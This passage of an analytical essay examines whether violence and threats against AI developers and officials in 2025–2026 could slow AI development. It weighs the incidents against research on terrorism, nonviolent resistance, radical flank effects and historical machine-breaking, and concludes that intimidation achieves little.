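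Miller predicted faster development because leaders who feared for their lives would rush towards the safety of technological superiority. This is a guess about psychology, and a frightened executive could instead resign or become too cautious to make bold decisions. A more ordinary reason to expect some acceleration is that the unthreatened rivals in the contest work harder, but total effort still falls unless the attack also makes the prize more valuable. A government could make the prize more valuable if it feared that foreign competitors would benefit from the attack, though this too is conjecture.

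Any organisation that receives threats will become more secretive about its staff and buildings. Miller expected much more secrecy than this, including classified research, cancelled outside audits and the loss of whistleblower protections. Those predictions are speculative, and a company can't cancel protections that employees have by law. If the predictions came true, the secrecy would do real damage, because hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

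Miller made two predictions about securitisation. He expected defence agencies to take over decisions about AI, with less public oversight. That was already happening in the United States for other reasons, as the classified annexes to its AI policies show, so it would be hard to tell how much an attack had contributed. He also expected governments to treat the AI safety movement as a threat, put it under surveillance and seize its assets. Payment companies, web hosts and venues, he predicted, would refuse to serve peaceful groups. This is conjecture, although banks and web hosts do tend to drop customers who might cause them trouble.

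Miller thought a single violent act could brand the entire movement as extremist. Politicians would cancel meetings with peaceful critics, and journalists would write about the crime instead of the risks from AI. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that radical environmental groups had stayed clearly separate from mainstream climate activism and had done it little harm. Neither offered data, but researchers can test for stigma fairly easily by comparing public opinion before and after an attack.

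After the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky wrote that violence had already harmed his cause. His indirect evidence was that some supporters of rapid AI development had been taunting people who fear extinction for not turning violent. He reasoned that they would never do this if they expected violence to slow AI down. He may be right about what the taunters believed, but they could be wrong about the effects of violence, and some may only have wanted to make their opponents look like hypocrites.

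Miller also expected conflict to promote leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and confrontation, while cautious researchers left the field or never joined it. This would be a serious harm if it happened. But people who are easily frightened by threats aren't necessarily the ones who worry about unsafe AI, and Miller gave no evidence that they are.

### Yudkowsky's case for universal law

Yudkowsky's own proposal follows from the replacement argument. If rivals can replace any developer that is stopped, a restriction has to cover them all. He wants a law that applies in every country and bans further growth in the capabilities of general AI systems.

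Yudkowsky starts from fairly libertarian principles and asks whom a product can hurt. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it can also harm people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can each try their own rules. If it could kill people on the other side of the planet, it is a matter for treaties. He puts superintelligence in this last group, so driving an AI company out of one city or country wouldn't protect the people who live there.

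The backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, and he made the same point about data centres abroad. They later added a provision to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules.

He also argues that private violence would add nothing useful to a law like this, because unpredictable attacks would frighten and offend the public, whose support the law needs.

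The contest suggests that a national law could still slow the race considerably. Suppose four of the five firms are American and an American law raises only their costs by 20%. Total effort falls by 13.8%, compared with 16.7% if the law covered all five. However, the foreign firm increases its effort by about a third, and its chance of winning rises from 20% to 31%. Each American firm's expected profit falls by about a quarter, which helps explain why companies so often cite China when lobbying against domestic rules.

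Whether a 13.8% cut counts as success depends on the goal. Someone who hopes safety research can catch up might be very pleased with it. Yudkowsky wouldn't be, because he wants capabilities to stop growing before anyone builds superintelligence, and the foreign firm would still be building.

His main precedent for a worldwide rule is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, he points out, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building them. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on many of the controls despite their hostility, because neither expected to fare well in a nuclear war. But their agreement faced little commercial pressure, since nobody was selling nuclear weapons to the public. Anthropic alone, by contrast, earns billions of dollars from its customers every quarter.

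## What has followed the attacks and threats since 2025?

Two months after Miller published his post, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat to its staff. More incidents followed in 2026:

| Date | Incident | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Reported threat to OpenAI's staff | None | Suspect still missing in April 2026 |
| 6 April 2026 | Shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home | Damage to the house | No finding in court by mid-2026 |
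| 10 April 2026 | Fire at Sam Altman's home, then a threat at OpenAI's headquarters | A burnt gate | Defendant pleaded not guilty |
| 12 April 2026 | Possible gunfire near Altman's home | None | Two arrests; OpenAI says it was unrelated |
| August 2026 (date of report) | Message to Claude about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | None | Anthropic told police; the sender says he was joking |

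In most of these cases the motive is either unknown or in dispute, so it isn't clear that they count as intimidation.

### Allegations and established facts

The suspect in the November threat had co-founded Stop AI, a small protest group that uses civil disobedience against OpenAI. According to Stop AI, he assaulted a member who wouldn't give him access to the group's money, and he made statements renouncing nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety. When he disappeared, it also warned the companies' security teams.

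Accounts of the threat differ. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes a senior member of OpenAI's security team telling staff there was no sign of "active threat activity". Companies have to act on such reports before anyone can check them, so even an unconfirmed threat can disrupt an office for an afternoon.

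The April attack on Altman's home is better documented. Authorities allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas set fire to an outside gate at the home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists several arson and explosives charges. The state charges carry a sentence of 19 years to life. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) adds two federal charges, for an unregistered firearm and for damaging property with explosives.

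Prosecutors say the man was carrying a document that opposed AI, warned of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. In it, he allegedly wrote that he had to set an example if he was going to urge others to kill. His lawyers say he was having an acute mental health crisis, and one of them called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

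At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that the man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the defence wasn't pursuing this at the time. A preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was set for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who might have helped him.

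The two accounts of his state of mind could both be true, since a person with psychosis can also have a political aim. But the passages the Associated Press quotes are about encouraging more violence and contain no specific demand of OpenAI, so even a badly frightened company wouldn't have known what to concede.

The gunfire two days later probably doesn't belong in a record of attacks on AI developers. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, and the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) gives no motive and doesn't mention Altman. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that there was no indication anyone had targeted his home. Connecting the two events, as people understandably did, makes the violence look like a campaign.

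The motive seems clearest in Indianapolis. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, sees these events as part of a longer trend. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) connects them with cases in Europe, including a power cut at French arms factories that an anarchist cell allegedly caused on the same night as the Indianapolis shooting. Lubrano may be right that such violence is increasing, as his title suggests, but he also notes that nobody has built a comprehensive worldwide database of anti-technology attacks. Without one, it's hard to separate a rise in violence from a rise in attention to it.

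### How companies and the authorities reacted

During the November lockdown, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. It also asked them to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothing with the company's logo.

After the April attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. He had been talking about the dangers of AI for years, so acknowledging those fears was hardly a concession to the attacker.

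The US attorney, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the attack as "an act of domestic terrorism", and an FBI official called it planned and targeted. This language partly fits Miller's prediction that violence would lead to securitisation. But the two federal charges are against one man, for a weapon and for property damage. Miller had predicted a far more drastic response, in which governments would put the whole AI safety movement under surveillance and seize its assets.

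The best evidence of surveillance concerns a company, Anthropic. In September 2026, the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. His evidence came from job advertisements and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. One manager described finding out about an hour in advance that a protest had been moved forward, which allowed an executive to avoid it. Anthropic's security staff also described a goal of "predictive and preventative" work in the interview.

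Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company later reported to police. That suggests the tracking sometimes identifies the right people, but its accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless people Anthropic also tracks.

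An August 2026 advertisement for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats to the company listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. That wording blurs the difference between watching for armed attackers and watching for protesters. Common Dreams reported that the technology journalist Brian Merchant mocked Anthropic's efforts to avoid protesters.

A user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights", according to The San Francisco Standard. Anthropic reported him to the police but refused to show them the messages, citing its policy. Boguslaw criticises the company for reporting him and then withholding the evidence, but many of the same critics would worry if a company handed over users' conversations whenever the police asked.

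The timing of Anthropic's monitoring weakens it as evidence for Miller's prediction that threats would make developers more secretive and more suspicious of their opponents. In the 2025 podcast interview, the manager said the protest had taken place the year before, so Anthropic was already tracking protests before anyone threatened OpenAI's staff in November 2025. The later incidents may still have led Anthropic to expand its monitoring.

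The reported measures also concern people and buildings. Miller instead predicted cancelled safety audits and classified research, which would do more damage to pacing.

The monitoring is also unlikely to cost enough to affect the pace of development. The advertised job pays up to $230,000 a year. At that maximum, a hundred such specialists would cost $23 million a year in salaries, about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

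### What happened to the campaign groups

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said the suspect had never been a member, but he had used their online forums. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI described one as "ambiguous". He asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group said yes, and he stopped posting there.

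Some of the stigma that Miller predicted appeared in the days after the attack. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about the suspect. She told Goldman that people were smearing her group by connecting it with the attack. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about the association.

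But both groups carried on. Sizemore thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people something else to do. Discord, which hosts PauseAI's forum, banned the suspect rather than the group, whereas Miller had predicted that companies would refuse to serve peaceful groups. A week or two of bad publicity harms a small organisation, but much less than Miller predicted. Measuring lasting stigma would require comparable surveys from before and after the attack.

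These groups were also under pressure from a longer-running argument about their rhetoric, and those that warn of extinction already had good reason to distance themselves from talk of violence. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that, before the November lockdown, an organisation quickly parted ways with the campaigner John Sherman after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

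Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and persistent critic of these groups, thinks condemning violence isn't enough. She told Goldman that young, anxious people "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even if nobody tells them to attack anyone. This is plausible, and the suspect's alleged writing about extinction fits it. But a great many people have heard the same warnings and done nothing violent, so the warnings aren't enough on their own to cause violence. Lubrano suggests the suspect may also have been influenced by the man accused of killing Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, whom he reportedly admired. If he did admire him, the publicity around that earlier attack may have mattered as much as anything he read about AI.

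Lubrano's conclusion is also nearly the opposite of Weiss-Blatt's. He supports better protection for executives and researchers and action against violent networks, but warns against treating lawful critics of AI as a security threat. Most opponents of AI are nonviolent and worry about real problems, such as lost jobs and environmental damage. If governments or companies ignore or repress them, he argues, their grievances may grow and the most radical groups will seem right that peaceful methods are useless, which could lead to more violence. He told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence only after people ignored their complaints.

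This warning rests on history and on reasoning about motives. Lubrano doesn't test it against data on AI, and there have been too few attacks to do so. The November case still gives a practical reason to take it seriously, because Stop AI itself warned the police and the companies about its co-founder. Activists who expect the authorities to treat them as suspects may be less willing to report a dangerous colleague, and outsiders would often struggle to spot that person without their help.

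### Did development slow?

OpenAI kept its offices open on the day of the April attack, and there is little sign that it slowed down afterwards. It released GPT-5.5 within a few weeks, but that isn't strong evidence because it must have done most of the work before the attack. The later models are stronger evidence, with GPT-6 Astra available by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

The frontier as a whole also kept moving, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November.

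Investment also grew. The largest technology companies' spending plans for 2026 rose by roughly 18% between February and July. These companies did not receive the most publicised threats, but they pay for much of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In November, investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares, despite any worries they may have had about violence.

The effect on hiring is harder to assess. The size of a developer's workforce doesn't show how many people turned down a job or left because they were afraid. Even a clear fall in recruitment would be hard to interpret, because companies also hire fewer people when money is short or when AI can do more of the work. Office closures are just as hard to interpret. In late summer 2026, for example, Anthropic advised its staff to work from home because its office security guards had authorised a strike over pay.

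So there was no large slowdown, but it's much harder to tell whether there was a small one. In the five-firm contest, a 20% rise in one firm's costs reduced total effort by about 4%. If intimidation slowed the frontier by that much, and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks on average, the average gap between leaders would grow by about two days.

These gaps vary a lot for other reasons. If their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) is four weeks, and we compare n gaps before the attack with n gaps after it, the two averages will typically differ by chance by about:

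4 weeks × √(2 / n)

Detecting a two-day change reliably, with an uncertainty of no more than about one day, would require nearly 1,600 gaps on each side of the attack, or about 200 years of data before it and another 200 after. If the gap doubled to 14 weeks, three gaps would be enough to detect the change. The record since April can therefore provide evidence against a dramatic effect, but it is too short to detect the two-day change predicted from the contest.

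In the month of the attack, Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026). In the same article, a security expert dismisses the company's warnings as hype. Someone looking only at public releases might mistake the decision to withhold the model for a result of the attack.

Two months later, the White House cracked down on Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes a critic who feared that the administration's approach would make it impossible to develop or release any new frontier models. The crackdown could have caused any slowdown that summer, and is a much more obvious explanation than the attacks and threats.

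People are more likely to attack AI companies when AI is advancing quickly and many others are angry about it. In *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, Nolan (2026) argued that the industry had done far too little to show ordinary people what they gain from AI. The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman a few days before the attack. If rapid progress helps provoke attacks, progress will usually still be rapid afterwards, so a simple before-and-after comparison will make intimidation look less effective than it is.

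One could measure how much OpenAI's pace changed after April and subtract the change at Anthropic and Google. This would remove some of these problems, since money and chip supplies affect all three companies. But the comparison would understate the attack's effect if the attack frightened the rivals too, and overstate the effect on OpenAI if the rivals sped up to take its customers. Miller's prediction that violence would speed up AI is hard to test for similar reasons. Development was fast after April, but it had been fast before, and nothing in the record connects the pace with executives' fear.

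### Local officials

Intimidation is more likely to work on a city council member than on OpenAI. Local officials usually have no security staff, gain little personally from a data centre, and give up only a modest job if they resign. Many employees at frontier developers, by contrast, own shares worth millions. Because a council may decide on a project by a few votes, frightening one or two members could change the result.

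But lawful opposition to data centres was growing at the same time. Transformer reported that the research group Data Center Watch found a "sharp escalation" in local activism in the second quarter of 2025, nearly a year before the shots at Gibson's home. A council that rejects a data centre after one of its members receives a threat may simply be listening to its voters. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to compare towns where officials received threats with towns that had equally strong lawful opposition but no threats.

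Even if a council gave in to threats, the effect on the AI race would be limited, because the developer could look for a site in another town. The effect on local democracy could be larger. If threats led officials to meet in private, residents who want to object peacefully would lose the most, and they would have one more reason to believe that nobody is listening.

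## How often does political violence achieve its aims?

AI developers have been attacked too rarely for anyone to estimate how often intimidation works, but political scientists have studied hundreds of violent campaigns with other aims, from civil wars to riots. None of these closely resembles a threat against a software company. Disruptive protest needs separate treatment, because people can block a road or occupy an office without putting anyone's life in danger.

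### Terrorist groups and their aims

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) compared the stated aims of 28 groups with the outcomes. These were all the groups the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. They had 42 aims in total, such as ending a military occupation or setting up an Islamic state. Abrahms counted an aim as a success if the group achieved it fully or partially, and attributed each success entirely to terrorism, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have helped.

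Despite these generous rules, the groups achieved only 3 of their 42 aims, or 7%. They had "limited success" on another four, which Abrahms counted as neither success nor failure. Counting these as successes would raise the rate to 17%. Economic sanctions, which have a poor reputation as a way to coerce governments, succeeded 34% of the time in the study that Abrahms considers most authoritative.

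The results differ according to whom the groups mainly attacked:

| Main targets | Aims | Full or partial success | Limited success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 28 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Military or diplomatic | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Abrahms considers the choice of target the main explanation for the pattern, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. Two of the three successes belong to Hezbollah, which forced international peacekeepers and later the Israeli army out of southern Lebanon. The third belongs to the Tamil Tigers, who controlled part of Sri Lanka until the army defeated them in 2009. If targets made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling in the bottom row would be about 3%. But one group's aims aren't independent of each other, so it makes more sense to count groups. Nine of the 28 groups mainly attacked military or diplomatic targets, and the chance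 that both successful groups would be among those nine if targets didn't matter is about 10%.

The kind of aim mattered too. Groups that wanted territory, or wanted a foreign army to leave, succeeded in three of eight cases. No group managed to destroy a country or transform its political system. The nine aims outside these categories, such as breaking off relations between the United States and Greece, all failed. A demand that a government halt AI development would probably belong with those nine.

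Abrahms explains the failures with a theory from social psychology, which holds that people infer someone's motives from the effects of their actions. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, whatever its actual demands, and governments don't like bargaining with such a group. Similarly, an executive whose home is attacked may conclude that the attacker wants him dead, and see no point in changing the company's policy.

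Abrahms used the State Department's list to avoid picking only famous victories, but the list tends to miss groups that succeeded, because a group that gets what it wants often stops fighting. Algeria's National Liberation Front, for example, attacked civilians during the war of independence and took power in 1962, so it would be unlikely to appear on a list from 2001. But the list also leaves out groups that failed because the police broke them up within months.

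### Did violence ever bring concessions?

Robert Pape, who studied suicide attacks, estimated a success rate of about 50%. Six of the eleven campaigns in his 1980 to 2003 sample were followed by significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven were in just three countries, and that Pape counted small gains as victories. For example, Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% over the same period.

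The gap between 7% and 50% therefore comes largely from different definitions of success. Pape's measures whether violence can get a government to do something it was reluctant to do, while Abrahms's measures whether the attackers got what they were fighting for. Frightening an AI developer into closing an office might count as a success by a standard like Pape's, but only Abrahms's standard is relevant to Miller's claim that intimidation won't overcome the incentives behind the AI race.

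Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) is a fairer test than either, because it compares rebels who used terrorism with rebels who didn't. It covers civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and defines terrorism as a systematic campaign of indiscriminate attacks on civilians in public places, meant to influence a wider audience. Fortna found that rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win or to reach a peace agreement, but their wars lasted longer. Terrorism seems to help some groups survive but not win. Desperate groups may be more likely to turn to terrorism, which would bias the comparison, and statistical controls can reduce that bias but not remove it.

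Two other studies found that terrorism brought real concessions:

- Jakana Thomas, in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014), examined African civil conflicts month by month from 1989 to 2010. Governments were more likely to negotiate with rebel groups that carried out more terrorist attacks, and also offered them more.
- Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, in *Does Terrorism Work?* (2010), found that attacks made Israelis who lived nearby more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians. Beyond a certain level, though, more violence had the opposite effect.

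Thomas's result is compatible with Fortna's, because rebels can get into negotiations and still lose. It does show that violence can change what a government does. But in both studies, the government faced organisations that might have been able to call off the attacks in return for a concession. An AI developer threatened by unconnected strangers has nobody to make a deal with.

Violence may also be better at wrecking agreements than at producing them. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argued, using a formal model and the case of Hamas, that extremists can derail a peace process by making each side doubt that the other can be trusted. Abrahms thinks a model and a single case are weak evidence that terrorism works in general. Even if Kydd and Walter are right, wrecking agreements does not help someone who wants the United States and China to sign an AI treaty.

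Abrahms accepts that terrorism often wins attention. About two years after Palestinian terrorists murdered eleven Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics, Yasser Arafat addressed the United Nations General Assembly. But the Palestinians' main demands remained unmet decades later.

### Armed and unarmed campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it had a discernible effect and achieved its stated goal within two years of ending. By this definition, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

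The 26% success rate is higher than Abrahms's 7% mainly because it describes a different kind of violence. Most of the violent campaigns came from a dataset of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so even this modest success rate mostly reflects large armed rebellions.

Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better partly because more people are willing to join them, and partly because a government that attacks unarmed people loses support at home and abroad. They estimate that when governments used violence, nonviolent campaigns were over six times more likely to succeed than violent ones. They also expected nonviolence to persuade more soldiers and police to change sides. Such defections more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success, but nonviolence had no statistically significant effect on how often they happened.

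The two halves of the dataset come from different sources, which makes the comparison less reliable. For the nonviolent half, the researchers searched the literature on protest movements and asked experts what was missing. They acknowledge that this may favour successes, because historians rarely record movements that police crush in their first weeks.

A simple calculation shows how serious the bias would have to be. If N is the number of nonviolent campaigns in the dataset and M is the number of failures missing from it, the nonviolent success rate falls to 26% when:

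0.53N / (N + M) = 0.26

This gives M ≈ 1.04N, so the researchers would need to have missed about one failed nonviolent campaign for every one they recorded. That isn't impossible, but the data on violent campaigns has gaps too, since it mostly leaves out uprisings that ended before 1,000 people had died. The nonviolent advantage could therefore be larger or smaller than it looks.

Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

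*Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* introduces a much longer dataset, which covers opposition movements from 1789 to 2019. Violent movements had no discernible relationship with how democratic a country became over the following decade, regardless of which social group dominated them. Countries tended to become more democratic after nonviolent movements led by workers, students or intellectuals, but not after those led by peasants or the urban middle classes. However, the overall result for nonviolent movements failed a check on whether countries with and without them had been following similar paths beforehand. People may be more likely to protest when a regime is already weakening, so the change may have been coming anyway.

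None of this gives a success rate for lawful pressure on AI developers. Stephan and Chenoweth define nonviolent resistance as action outside normal political channels, such as mass strikes and boycotts, and exclude lobbying, elections and legislation. They also left out major social and economic campaigns, such as the American civil rights movement, that would have been closer comparisons for a group like PauseAI.

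### Riots, protests and voters

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examines how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected presidential voting. It compares counties that had a protest within 100 miles during the previous two years with counties that did not. Nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent protests lowered it. The Democrats were the party of civil rights by then, so their vote share is a rough measure of support for the protesters' cause.

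Protests don't happen at random, and places near them might have voted differently anyway. Wasow used rainfall to address this problem. After Martin Luther King was assassinated in April 1968, violent protests broke out in many cities, but rain kept people at home in some of them. Wasow first used rainfall to predict where violent protests would happen, then compared the November vote with those predictions. In counties that were at least 90% white, violent protests cut the Democratic vote share by an estimated 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rainfall before the assassination, or later in April when most of the unrest had ended, had no clear relationship with the vote.

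The size of the effect remains uncertain. A simpler comparison for the same month gives a fall of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so a few storms could strongly influence the result. Even the smaller effect may have mattered in the 1968 election, which was very close. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming an effect of about two points, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

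News coverage seems to be an important part of the explanation. Nonviolent protests led newspapers to write about civil rights, particularly when the police or white vigilantes attacked the protesters, while violence by protesters led newspapers to write about riots and disorder. Peaceful protesters could still get plenty of attention. Between December 1962 and mid-1963, the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 48%.

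Other studies of American unrest, several of which Wasow reviews, found gains from violence. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that a riot in Los Angeles brought some new voters to the polls and increased support for certain education funding measures. Richard Fording found that riots led to higher welfare spending under some conditions. William Gamson's 1975 history of American protest groups concluded that unruly groups did better than nonviolent ones, but suggested that unruliness might only work when the public already sympathises with the group. Gamson's cases end in 1945, before most households had a television.

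These findings don't necessarily conflict with the voting results, since officials may sometimes spend money to calm a city even while voters elsewhere turn against the rioters. Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying lessons from the 1960s directly to the present, because racial politics has changed and the destruction then was far greater. The dispute continues for recent protests. *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) describes the evidence on whether violence helps or harms a movement as inconclusive.

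### Experiments on public support

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to read about peaceful or violent activists. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 results of this general kind, with 4,598 participants in total. Nonviolence increased outsiders' support by a modest 0.25 standard deviations compared with violence. If support follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about nonviolent activists would be more supportive than one who read about violent activists about 57% of the time.

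Violent tactics on their own had an average effect of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), so it's not clear that violence reduced support. It may just have failed to win people over, whereas nonviolence did win them over. Publication bias could also distort the average in either direction, since journals prefer striking results and few researchers would be eager to publish evidence that violence works.

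In a larger survey experiment, Dahlum and colleagues questioned more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in 2019 and found a stronger preference for nonviolent movements (*Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*). Respondents held this strong preference mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally right, rather than because they expected it to work. If people judge activism over AI the same way, evidence that threats sometimes succeed wouldn't make threats much more acceptable to the public.

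However, this moral objection can weaken. In *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, Orazani, Wohl and Leidner described invented movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom to about 1,400 people across three experiments. Participants were more willing to support violence if the movement had tried nonviolence first and failed. This fits Lubrano's warning that ignoring peaceful critics of AI could make violence more likely, although tolerating violence by an invented movement is very different from committing it.

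### Do radicals help moderates?

Miller predicted that one violent act could make the whole AI safety movement look extremist. Sociologists call this a negative radical flank effect. The effect can also be positive, if moderates seem more reasonable next to the radicals.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether one group's radical tactics affect support for a more moderate group. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants first read about a group whose tactics were either moderate or radical. In the animal-rights experiment, the moderate version held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The radical version blocked traffic, threw animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against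 farmers or meat producers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

Radical tactics made people like the radical group less but the moderate group slightly more. Support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. In the climate experiment, people also became a little more willing to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions. Making the radical group's goals more radical had no clear effect on support for the moderates.

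This result and earlier research that found little sign of a negative effect count against Miller's prediction. But Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive effect, because people read about the two groups one after the other, which made them easy to compare. The experiment presented two separate organisations, whereas in real life opponents can work hard to connect moderates with radicals. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters asked PauseAI about the suspect because he had posted on its forum.

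The radical group also mixed disruption, damage to property and calls for violence, so the results don't separate the effect of each. Participants didn't read about an attempt to kill someone, so a small effect from road blockades and animal blood is not evidence that attacks on people help peaceful campaigners.

### What carries over to AI developers?

Companies may be easier to frighten than governments. They have no army, their staff can resign, and they can drop a product without giving up territory or power. The low success rates of terrorist groups could therefore underestimate how often a company would give in, and campaigns against particular industries are a better guide.

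But a concession from a company achieves much less, because it binds only that company. Suppose that five developers each had an independent 7% chance of giving in, as in Abrahms's study. The chance that all five would do so is:

0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1 in 600,000

Even with Pape's 50% success rate, the chance that all the developers would give in would be only about 3%. That figure treats their decisions as independent, but an attack on one developer could frighten the others, so the true chance would be higher. However, an attack could also bring government protection for all of them, and developers abroad might not feel threatened.

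The groups in these studies were also far larger and more persistent than the people who have threatened AI developers. Those in Abrahms's sample had been active since 1978 on average, and most still achieved none of their aims. A lone attacker has fewer resources, so there is little reason to expect one to do better.

The research on public opinion probably applies best to AI. The main proposals for slowing AI are laws and treaties, which politicians are unlikely to adopt without public support. Most of the evidence suggests that violence wins less support than peaceful protest, though the difference could be smaller for AI because many people are angry at AI companies.

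## What happened to other technologies whose makers were threatened?

Threats against a company or a laboratory resemble the pressure on AI developers more closely than civil wars do, and in several such cases the threatened activity shrank. It's hard to tell how much of the decline came from fear. People tend to attack industries that many others also dislike, so politicians, customers and investors may be turning away from them for their own reasons.

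The outcome probably depends on how much profit is at stake, whether the state supports the activity, how many other sites or firms could take it over, and whether there are independent political or economic reasons to stop.

The famous cases aren't a representative sample. Historians write about dramatic victories and defeats, while threats that everyone ignored leave few records. Successful threats go unrecorded too, because a company that drops a project after a threat has good reason not to say so, and nobody knows whether more failed threats or more successful ones are missing.

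### Machine-breaking in England

Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites broke textile machinery that they blamed for low wages and lost jobs. Some employers in Nottinghamshire raised wages for a while. In 1812, Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected areas, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

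The machines the Luddites opposed spread anyway. By one contemporary estimate, the number of machine-driven shears for finishing cloth in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 by 1820. A mill owner who gave in to the Luddites still had to compete with others who hadn't.

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 are more likely to have had a lasting effect. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, and the riots included more than 3,000 incidents of all kinds across 45 counties. The rioters seem to have killed nobody. The authorities passed 252 death sentences, carried out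 19 of them, and shipped nearly 500 people to Australia.

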